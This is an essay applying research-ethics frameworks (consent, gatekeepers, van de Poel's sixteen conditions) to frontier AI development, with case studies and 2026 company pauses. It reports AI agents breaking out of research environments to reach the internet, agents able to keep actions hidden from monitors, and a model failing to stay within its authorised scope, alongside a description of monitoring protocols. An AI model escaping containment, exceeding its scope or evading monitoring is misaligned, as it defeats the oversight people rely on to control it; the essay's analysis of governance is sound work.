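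A gatekeeper also needs legitimate authority, which on this account means that their role entitles them to make the decision and the group recognises their authority. The CIOMS guidelines further require the gatekeeper to have the power to approve the same kind of intervention outside research. For example, a health council that can order fluoridation can permit a trial of it.

In *Researchers' perceptions of ethical challenges in cluster randomized trials*, experienced researchers reported difficulty identifying who could legitimately speak for a municipality or a social group. *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials in health research?* argues that such representatives, or gatekeepers, should have a more limited role, since a research ethics board can waive consent when individuals can't be asked.

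The CIOMS condition is the hardest for AI companies to meet. A government can let companies do business on its territory, but no official has the authority to expose the rest of the world to a risk of extinction. An American president, for example, couldn't give permission for a dangerous training run on behalf of a farmer in Malawi.

Medical researchers don't always follow these rules carefully. *Informed Consent in Pragmatic Trials* examined trials of treatments under everyday conditions, published between 2014 and 2019. Researchers obtained consent in 85% of them and reported a waiver or no consent in 7%. When they explained why they hadn't obtained consent, their reasons fell short of international standards. *Cluster over individual randomization* (2020) reviewed cluster trials, in which researchers assign people to treatments in groups. It found only one trial whose researchers explicitly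 justified their waiver by showing that asking for consent was infeasible and the risk minimal. *Loopholes in the Research Ethics System?* (London, Taljaard and Weijer, 2020) discusses the perception that waivers are easier to justify in cluster trials, even if each person receives the treatment individually. An AI company could fairly object to being held to a standard that many researchers don't meet, though the standard would still be a good one.

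The table tests the catastrophe version of the charge against each of these routes.

| Route | Main conditions | Which frontier AI meets | Which it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| General waiver (45 CFR 46.116) | Minimal risk; impracticable otherwise; identifying details only if needed; no adverse effect on rights and welfare; information afterwards where appropriate | Asking 8 billion people is impracticable | Nobody can show that the risk is minimal or that people's welfare is safe |
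| Waiver for public programmes (45 CFR 46.116) | State or local officials run or approve the study; it examines a public benefit or service; impracticable otherwise | Impracticability | A private company's general-purpose system isn't a public programme |
| Emergency exception (21 CFR 50.24) | Life-threatening situation; unsatisfactory treatments; patients unable to consent; prospect of direct benefit; community consultation; public disclosure; independent monitoring | Some people are dying of diseases that AI might help cure | Most people are healthy and able to answer; no evidence of direct benefit to each person; no consultation of everyone exposed |
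| Cluster trial with a waiver (Ottawa Statement, CIOMS) | Consent not feasible; minimal risk; important social value, under CIOMS | Nobody can avoid the risk individually; the social value could be very large | Minimal risk |
| Gatekeeper permission (Ottawa Statement, CIOMS) | A role that carries authority over the decision; recognition by the group; power to approve the same thing outside research | Governments have authority over companies on their territory | No gatekeeper has authority over everyone exposed |

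### Cambridge and the Florida Keys

Some communities have decided for themselves whether to accept a risky technology. In community authorisation, a community approves, through a vote or a recognised body, an intervention that its members cannot individually avoid. This has sometimes worked well for technologies that frightened people at least as much as AI does now.

In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Some scientists feared that an altered bacterium might escape and make people ill. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held a public hearing on 23 June, the day the National Institutes of Health published safety guidelines for the research. On 7 July the city council voted for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, which it later extended.

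The city then appointed a review board of residents. Its members included a structural engineer, a former mayor and a nun who worked as a nurse, but no molecular biologists. They spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the federal guidelines with some additional safeguards, and the council made this law in February. The city's rules also covered private laboratories, whereas the federal guidelines applied only to publicly funded research. The feared epidemic never occurred, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

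The Cambridge board is good evidence that ordinary people can judge a technical risk. It also had real power, because the council had already stopped the experiments and could have banned them. But not everyone at risk consented. Residents who disagreed still lived near the laboratory, and a dangerous bacterium could have spread to neighboring Somerville, whose residents had no say.

The company Oxitec planned a trial in Key Haven, a small residential community in the Florida Keys. It wanted to release genetically modified male mosquitoes to reduce the population of a species that spreads dengue and Zika. In two non-binding referendums held on the same day in November 2016, about 58% of voters across Monroe County, which contains the Keys, supported the release, but about 65% of voters in Key Haven opposed it.

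The mosquito control board respected both results by dropping Key Haven and looking for another site in the county. Oxitec later replaced the mosquito with a newer version, and in August 2020 the board voted four to one to approve a trial. Releases began on other islands in spring 2021, without a new referendum. People there had voted in 2016 on the general idea, but not on this mosquito or on a trial in their neighbourhood.

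The two votes show how much the outcome depends on who counts as part of the community. If only the county's vote had counted, a majority who lived elsewhere could have imposed the trial on people who had rejected it. The board was able to avoid this because mosquitoes released on one island mostly stay there.

### Risks that cross borders

Target Malaria, an international research group, hopes eventually to release mosquitoes with a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild population because nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit it. As a first step, the group released several thousand modified sterile males without a gene drive in the village of Bana, Burkina Faso, in July 2019, after the national biosafety agency approved the plan. It sought the village's collective agreement to the release, and asked individuals for consent to activities such as collecting mosquitoes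 in their homes. Critics, including the environmental organisation ETC Group, complained that people in the area hadn't been properly informed or consulted.

On 11 August 2025, Target Malaria released a second type of modified mosquito, again without a gene drive, in the village of Souroukoudingan. It had permission from national regulators. Eleven days later, the country's military government suspended all the group's activities and ordered its samples destroyed.

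Burkina Faso could refuse, but the officials who refused had taken power by force, and it is doubtful that they spoke for the villagers. They also acted only after the release, though the delay mattered less because the modified trait was expected to disappear from the wild population. A gene drive, by contrast, could keep spreading after a government withdrew its consent, and malaria mosquitoes can travel long distances on the wind, so no single village or country could authorise a release for everyone affected. In 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed that researchers should seek the consent or approval of potentially affected indigenous peoples and local communities, where applicable, before releasing organisms with gene drives.

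People can also refuse an experiment because of what it might lead to. The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, was a Harvard plan to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon and study how the particles behaved. The results might have helped people judge whether spraying much larger quantities could cool the planet. The team planned a first flight from northern Sweden for June 2021 to test its equipment, without releasing anything.

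The Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people, and Swedish environmental groups objected in February 2021. The dust would have done almost no physical harm, and the first flight wouldn't have released any. They objected mainly to the technology the experiment was meant to advance and to not being consulted. In March the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight, and the project's advisory committee recommended suspending it until the public had been consulted. Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

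An American ethics review board would have set these objections aside because it isn't supposed to consider long-range effects. The Saami Council focused almost entirely on those effects. Critics of AI similarly object to training runs that are harmless in themselves but bring more dangerous systems closer.

The Harvard researchers had an advisory committee and listened to it, so they stopped. In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, an American start-up, launched two balloons carrying sulphur dioxide from Mexico without asking anyone. Mexico announced a ban the following January. If only conscientious developers ask for permission, refusing it may leave the technology to less careful ones. AI companies often make this argument about their rivals, and SCoPEx gives it some support, but the same risk is also a reason to make permission compulsory.

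### Asking the whole planet

Philosophers have thought about global consent mostly in connection with geoengineering. In a 2009 paper, David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer adapted the ethics of research on people and animals to experiments on the climate. Under their proposal, scientists would need the consent of the global public, "voiced through their governmental representatives", before doing any research beyond computer models. They would also have to seek a good balance of risks and benefits, distribute both fairly, and make each experiment no longer, larger or more powerful than necessary to answer its question.

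Under the last of these rules, an AI developer that wanted to learn how people use an agent would release the least capable version that could answer the question, to as few people as possible. Iterative deployment only partly follows this rule, because the company releases weaker systems first but releases them to hundreds of millions of people.

The rule about consent is more difficult. A government that agrees for its citizens gives something closer to gatekeeper permission than to consent. Each government can also speak at most for its own people, so a global risk would need the approval of nearly all governments. If each of the United Nations' 193 members independently had a 2% chance of refusing, the chance that all would agree would be about 2%. A majority vote would be easier to win, but it would leave some countries in Key Haven's position.

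Other proposals are less demanding. The Oxford Principles, which British academics drew up in 2009, say that researchers should notify and consult the people affected by geoengineering research and "ideally" obtain their prior informed consent. Pak-Hang Wong noted in 2016 that people who demand consent to geoengineering rarely explain which kind they mean, and compared explicit, implicit and hypothetical consent. He suggested that people could consent through institutions they accept, which comes closest to community authorisation. This requires an institution people accept, and the cases from Cambridge to Sweden show what one would need.

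### What a global risk lacks

Community authorisation worked best where the experiment had a definite location. Key Haven could refuse Oxitec's experiment because Oxitec could run it somewhere else. A town can refuse a data centre in much the same way, but the company can build it elsewhere and train the same model. The town avoids the noise and the demand for electricity but is as exposed to an AI catastrophe as before.

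The communities also had a recognised body to decide for them, or at least to object. Governments can sometimes create one for the whole world. After smallpox was eradicated, the remaining known stocks of the virus ended up in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. The World Health Assembly, in which almost every country has a vote, has allowed them to keep the virus temporarily for research, and a World Health Organization committee must approve the experiments. Few people have heard of this committee, and nobody asked for their individual consent, but this arrangement gives governments a way to decide together on a risk to everyone.

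Smallpox is easier to control than AI, since only two laboratories are allowed to hold the virus and neither sells it. Several competing companies build frontier AI, and their governments want the economic and military benefits. No international body can forbid them to train or release a model.

A body like the World Health Assembly could supply the recognised authority that AI development lacks, but its power to refuse would depend on when it was asked. Cambridge halted the riskier experiments while it decided whether to allow them. Burkina Faso could still intervene after the mosquitoes had been released because they carried no gene drive. If a model could copy itself onto other people's computers, the body would have to decide before the developer finished training it.

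## Sixteen conditions for responsible experiments, applied to frontier AI

An international body with the power to refuse AI models would still need a standard for deciding when to refuse one. Van de Poel offers a standard that doesn't depend on each person's consent. He holds that people may introduce an experimental technology if they meet sixteen conditions, including approval by a democratic body.

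### From three codes to sixteen conditions

Van de Poel began with the four principles that Beauchamp and Childress set out for medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy, and justice. He then went through the Nuremberg Code, the 2013 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, and the section of the Common Rule that lists what a review board must check. He labelled each article with the principle or principles behind it, and nearly every obligation fitted at least one. He found no specific obligations of justice in the Nuremberg Code, and suggests that this is because its writers were responding to Nazi crimes and nobody has revised it since.

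Next he grouped similar obligations and asked whether each made sense for a technology that may affect people nobody can identify, in ways nobody can predict. He kept the duty to stop a harmful experiment. He dropped the requirement for scientifically qualified experimenters, because companies, engineers and governments all take part in introducing a technology, and asked for a clear division of responsibilities instead. He also drew on writers outside medicine, including Popper, Collingridge and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that a society needs resilience to cope with dangers it hasn't foreseen. In shortened form, the conditions are:

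1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits
2. Monitoring of data and risks, with care for privacy
3. Ability and willingness to change or stop the experiment
4. Containment of risks as far as reasonably possible
5. Deliberate scaling up, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more
6. A flexible set-up that doesn't lock society into the technology
7. No experiments that undermine resilience
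8. A reasonable expectation of social benefits
9. Clear responsibilities for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment
10. Information for the people exposed
11. Approval by democratically legitimised bodies
12. Influence for the people exposed over how the experiment runs and when it stops
13. A way for them to withdraw
14. Exclusion of vulnerable people, or extra protection or particular benefits for them
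15. A fair distribution of hazards and benefits
16. Reversible harm or, failing that, compensation

Van de Poel's conditions weaken two medical rules that matter for a possible catastrophe. He replaces the Nuremberg Code's ban on deadly or disabling experiments with a duty of reasonable containment, because nobody can promise that a new technology will harm no one. The medical codes also require comparing an experiment's risks with its benefits, but he asks only for a reasonable expectation of benefits, because nobody has the figures for a comparison.

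These changes make sense for Google Glass. But frontier AI easily meets the condition about benefits through its possible medical uses alone, and would still meet it if the chance of extinction were 20%. None of the sixteen conditions limits how bad the worst outcome may be, so whoever approves the experiment would have to set that limit.

Van de Poel treats the conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can outweigh, and he expects people to revise them as they gain experience. He doesn't intend them as a checklist. An AI company that met fourteen of the sixteen might still be acting wrongly if the two it failed were containment and approval.

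### Adapting the conditions to AI and to work

Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, including van de Poel, turned the conditions into procedures for testing AI in schools and universities in *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (2025). They grade teaching software on a six-level scale of automation. At level 2 the software assists a teacher who keeps full control, and at level 6 it controls everything.

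They want software to go through prototype trials, then a field experiment, then a second one with a representative sample. They recommend these stages at the lower levels and would require them from level 4, where teachers begin to hand over supervision. Researchers would also have to look for side effects, and state in advance how they expect the software to work and when they would stop the trial.

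Dekker and colleagues' procedure for democratic approval borrows from American biosafety rules, which let local committees pass high-risk proposals to a national body that holds public hearings. An ethics committee and a council of students and staff could approve level 2 software. They could refer cases to a national public committee from level 3, and would have to at level 6. An AI agent that works for days without supervision is much closer to level 6 than to level 2, so the same rule would send many frontier systems to such a committee. Setting up that committee is the only part of the proposal that existing research institutions couldn't manage alone. Nobody has yet tested the procedures.

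Workplaces need similar rules. Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, cites tests in which companies experimented with wages and careers on online work platforms. Mollen argues that companies should face the same ethical demands as university scientists, partly because scientists can otherwise escape review by working with a company. The conditions on influence and withdrawal are especially important for workers, because a freelancer whose platform secretly tests a lower rate of pay can leave the experiment only by giving up the income.

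*LLMs beyond the lab* (Mollen, 2025) applies the same four principles to tests of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in everyday settings. Mollen counts concerns about superintelligence among the thrilling but unlikely scenarios that van de Poel warns about. That position has been harder to maintain since the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, which showed that a loss of control can happen in practice, although it didn't involve a superintelligence.

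### Learning and monitoring

Developers meet the first condition only if they couldn't have learned the same things without exposing the public. Mollen gives several reasons why laboratory tests aren't enough. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, miss abilities that nobody thought to look for, and good results on them may not carry over to everyday use. No test of a model can measure how many jobs it will automate.

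*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built to work on tasks for a long time revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests. This supports the argument for learning from use, but it also shows that a company can learn a lot from use by its own staff before involving the public.

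In September, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found and used unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own set-up to move between systems and reach the live internet. The exercise didn't require the public to take part, so OpenAI could have tried something similar before the Hugging Face breach, although weaker agents might have found less.

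Monitoring has improved. Before the breach, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and didn't cover every run in which a model used tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a stricter system. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it generates each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems to investigate. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. Otherwise they are expected to pause the run. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

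A company wouldn't spend that much on a gesture, but outsiders have found gaps. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its released products. METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

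The contents page of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists sections on who is responsible for managing risks and on reporting incidents to outsiders. This goes some way towards a clear division of responsibilities inside the company, but the division is less clear outside it. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* objects that much current regulation makes individuals responsible for AI safety when they are the subjects of an experiment on society. For example, a warning to check a chatbot's answers leaves the user to catch the developer's mistakes.

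### Stopping and scaling up

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", in which it asked companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None did. In 2026, two companies voluntarily stopped parts of their work.

| When (2026) | What the company stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
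| July | OpenAI: internal access to its long-running model | It wrote new tests and worked on the model's alignment |
| July to August | OpenAI: research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Work resumed piece by piece under tighter controls |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release; its largest planned run stayed on hold | The largest run went ahead on 28 August |
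| Announced 31 August | Anthropic: outside cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier training environments | The pause on the training environments lasted several weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training and tool use by its most capable models | Training resumed after 11 days |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI: the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The company held the model back |

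The August pause was the first time OpenAI had halted parts of AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Reuters reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is perhaps the strongest evidence that the company is willing to stop, because it gave up a finished product while its competitors were releasing theirs.

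Whether the company fixed the faults matters more than how short the pauses were. A bigger weakness is that OpenAI itself chose when to stop and restart. In a drug trial, an independent committee can recommend stopping even if the sponsor wants to continue. Nobody outside OpenAI had to agree before it resumed training on 1 October, and the public learned of the restart on 23 October.

Competition makes long pauses harder. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks the companies exaggerate the need for coordination. "They could just stop unilaterally," he said in a Reuters article carried by The Standard. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said senior people at the companies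 have convinced themselves that stopping alone would make things worse.

OpenAI's pauses partly support Irving, since the company stopped alone several times and survived. But an 11-day pause sets a company back much less than a two-year pause, during which a careless rival might overtake it.

A developer can't stop the experiment after publishing a model's weights, even if it wants to. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone copy and modify them. Open models have benefits that closed ones lack, including letting outside researchers examine them. Still, releasing weights fails the third condition by design, and the failure becomes more serious as models become more capable.

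The record on scaling up is mixed. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to study models' behaviour and check its safeguards, in line with van de Poel's fifth condition. It then released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes the model as the product of OpenAI's largest training run ever, which used more than 100,000 specialised chips. Selected organisations received Astra on 3 September, and paying customers were to follow within days. That gap is long enough to notice that a service is crashing, but too short to learn whether it makes people dependent or puts them out of work.

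OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cybersecurity tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company accepts the limits will also stop some businesses and agencies from using the model to find their own weaknesses. This drawback of containment also affects resilience, because the same kind of agent can make the internet safer or attack it, depending on who finds a flaw first. While trying to break its own defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on, and reported it so that the maintainers could release a fix.

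Lock-in is already visible on a small scale. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users attached to the old model objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. People will resist losing a model much harder once hospitals and tax offices depend on it.

### Fairness and repair

The conditions on justice protect people who carry more than their share of the risk. Under van de Poel's conditions, developers must keep vulnerable people out of the experiment, give them extra protection or ensure that they particularly benefit. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, almost three years after launching the chatbot and a few weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued. Teenagers also benefit from using ChatGPT as a tutor, but they would have benefited just as much if the controls had been in place from the beginning.

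OpenAI can point to a plan for sharing the rewards. In an October 2025 reorganisation, its non-profit foundation received a stake of about a quarter of the company. The stake was then worth around $130 billion, and the foundation promised an initial $25 billion for health research and making society more resilient to AI. Few companies give away nearly as much. But the foundation decides who benefits, so a farmer in Malawi can't demand a share, despite bearing the same risk of catastrophe as an OpenAI shareholder.

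Compensation works best when the victims are easy to identify and can sue. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The organisations need this information before they can repair anything or claim damages. Compensating people for a gradual loss of work or trust would be much harder.

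### Being informed and having a say

OpenAI has sometimes informed the public quickly. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold for such capabilities. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anyone who read both posts knew about the danger before Astra was released, but had no say in the release.

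The companies have let people influence how their models behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. The same year, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI. These projects partly satisfy the twelfth condition, but it also covers setting up and stopping an experiment, and the 1,000 Americans were not asked whether Anthropic should build its next model.

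OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework, judged that Astra had crossed the framework's highest threshold for cybersecurity, and decided which safeguards were good enough for release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework by mid-August. The old rules may well have needed improvement, and OpenAI says it will involve outside organisations, but a company that sets and applies the rules for its own experiments isn't the kind of body van de Poel has in mind.

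OpenAI appears to agree in principle. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) states that AGI "must be democratically governed" and that this requires an informed public debate. Debate can inform a decision, but it lets people govern a technology only if somebody has the authority to act on what they conclude.

### What the law authorises

Defenders of the industry can argue that elected governments already supply this authority. Their strongest example is the European Union, whose Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, after years of public negotiation. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million,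 whichever is higher, and ask for a dangerous model to be restricted or withdrawn from the market.

Legislators who knew about the danger and chose to regulate these models rather than ban them have done more than tolerate them. But they approved a category before Astra existed, much as voters across the Florida Keys approved the general idea of modified mosquitoes. No official has to approve a general-purpose model before its release. In medicine, legislatures don't vote on individual drugs, but they give an agency the power to refuse them. The Commission's power mostly applies after a model is on sale.

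The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. This exempts much of what worries people who fear a catastrophe during training.

In the United States, the argument for approval has to rest mainly on elections. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump won and repealed it on his first day in office. Voters could have learned of this plan before the election, and democracies let governments act on promises that few voters read. But a presidential election combines hundreds of issues into one choice, so it is weak evidence of what people want on any one of them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state regulation of AI,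 which does little to suggest a mandate for leaving AI companies unregulated.

State legislatures have come closer to setting a limit. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths. The governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed it and left a law requiring developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The governors were elected too, so their decisions have democratic authority. But under the bans they rejected, developers would have been the first to judge whether their own models were too risky to release, and neither state has put an official in charge of approving models in advance.

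The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, authorises even less. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee on each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary, Congress didn't vote on it, and nobody can enforce it in court. Such an agreement may improve the companies' conduct, and independent auditors would be welcome. It can't give anyone outside a company the power to refuse a release, because the company can ignore it.

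The absence of a rule against an activity isn't a decision to permit it. People may generally do what the law doesn't forbid, but that principle is a protection against punishment under rules nobody has made. No law stopped Facebook from filtering its users' news feeds to study their emotions, but no legislature had considered the experiment and approved it. Toleration becomes something like approval only when a body knows about an activity, has the power to stop it and decides to let it continue. The EU comes close to this for the sale of AI models, but no legislature has come close for their development.

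In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, it would prohibit superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a new cabinet-level agency. After the November elections, Sanders called on "the new Democratic majority" to act. Whatever its prospects, the bill shows what a real decision would look like, because development would wait for Congress rather than proceed ahead of it.

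### What people tell pollsters

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Requiring buy-in as well as safety would give the public authority over the decision, since people could refuse even a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe.

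The statement doesn't define buy-in, which could mean a majority in a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature. It also doesn't specify whether it means the American public or the world's. Van de Poel's condition is clearer on one point, because it requires a body that people can hold to account to make the decision, and public opinion can support that decision but not replace it.

| Survey | Who took part | What it asked | Result |
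|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, spring 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slows, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules | 80% for keeping the rules, 9% for speed |
| Pew Research Center, spring 2025 | Adults in 25 countries | Whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited | In the median country, 34% more concerned, 16% more excited and 42% equally both |
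| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, developers should build superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% said as quickly as possible |
| NBC News, early 2026 | 1,000 registered US voters | Whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 57% said the risks do, 34% the benefits |

These results are similar, but some are stronger evidence than others. The Future of Life Institute was campaigning for a ban when it ran its poll, and few people would reject a technology that was "proven safe". Gallup's result is better evidence because most people preferred rules even if it meant slower development. But Gallup didn't mention what they might lose from the delay, such as earlier treatments for a disease. NBC asked people to judge AI in general, and someone can think its risks are greater than its benefits without wanting Congress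 to stop it.

None of these polls found strong public support for building superintelligence quickly or majority support for stopping all AI development. The most natural reading is that many Americans want development to continue under enforced rules. That is closer to van de Poel's conditions than to the present arrangement or a permanent ban.

Opinions can also change, sometimes because of paid campaigns. Leading the Future, a campaign group, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates opposed to strict AI regulation. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates in favour of safeguards. Political spending is legal and other industries do it too, but approval would mean less if the companies seeking it had paid for much of the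 campaign.

### Whose approval counts

An Illinois bill, SB 315, addresses frontier AI. Even if the state's legislature had to approve every new model, it would represent fewer than 13 million people, or about 0.2% of the world's population. The United States has about 4% and the EU about 6%. Most of the people put at risk by a model that could endanger everyone would live outside the United States and the EU.

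International law gives some support to the idea that a government can't authorise harm to its neighbours. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged crops and forests in Washington state. An arbitration tribunal ruled in 1941 that no country has the right to let people use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held that a country must assess an industrial project beforehand if it might cause significant environmental harm across a border.

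These rulings require countries to look for serious harm in advance and prevent it, but not to get their neighbours' consent. Applied to AI, they would require the American government to assess the danger to other countries before it lets a company take a serious risk, but wouldn't give each of those countries a veto. This requirement is much easier to meet than global approval.

People abroad have some reason to want more than an American assessment. In the same Pew survey, a median of 37% across the 25 countries trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the EU and 27% for China. The US government answers mainly to American voters, and Malawians can't vote it out if it underestimates the danger to them.

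Refusal has the same limits as approval. If Congress banned superintelligence, Chinese companies could continue, and the people Congress meant to protect would still be exposed to whatever those companies built. Defenders of rapid development conclude that American restraint is pointless or dangerous. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, instead wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiates an agreement with China. His proposal fits the problem, because two governments that jointly controlled most frontier development could stop most of it, though they would still be deciding for the other 6.5 billion or so people in the world.

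### What a majority can approve

Suppose a world assembly did vote, and representatives of 60% of humanity approved a new model. Opponents could still say they hadn't agreed to risk their lives. Van de Poel recognises this danger of a tyranny of the majority, in which a democratic decision demands unacceptable sacrifices from some people for the common good. He relies on the other conditions to prevent it. Those outvoted could still influence the experiment, withdraw from it, and expect fair treatment and compensation.

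Those protections work for a trial of self-driving cars in one city, where a resident who loses the vote can avoid some of the streets, complain to the operator and claim damages after an accident. They fail when the danger is extinction, the kind of risk that makes a majority's approval most troubling, because nobody could withdraw or be compensated. Condition 13 also brings back the veto that led van de Poel to give up individual consent.

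A vote on a risk of human extinction, however, differs from typical majority tyranny because the majority would face the same danger as the minority, which gives it a reason to be careful. The Nazi doctors put prisoners in ice water to help people who would never be put there themselves. But even when everyone faces the same danger, the benefits may be unequal. An ill voter of 80 may gain more from a faster cure, and lose fewer years if things go wrong, than a healthy voter of 20.

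A fair vote would also change what the losers could complain about. At present, a person who fears frontier AI can object that a few executives decided for her how much danger she should accept. After a vote in which she had the same say as everyone else, she could still think the decision was wrong and campaign to reverse it, but she would no longer be subject to somebody's private judgement. This is roughly why many people put up with nuclear power stations, wars and speed limits they voted against.

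Majorities have limited authority over people's lives. Most democracies have constitutions that stop a majority from imprisoning or killing people just to benefit itself, and a vote to run the Dachau experiments would not have made them acceptable. If each person has a claim against others exposing them to a serious chance of death, a vote can help decide how small the chance must be and who has to prove it is that small, but it can't make a 20% chance acceptable to someone who could not opt out.
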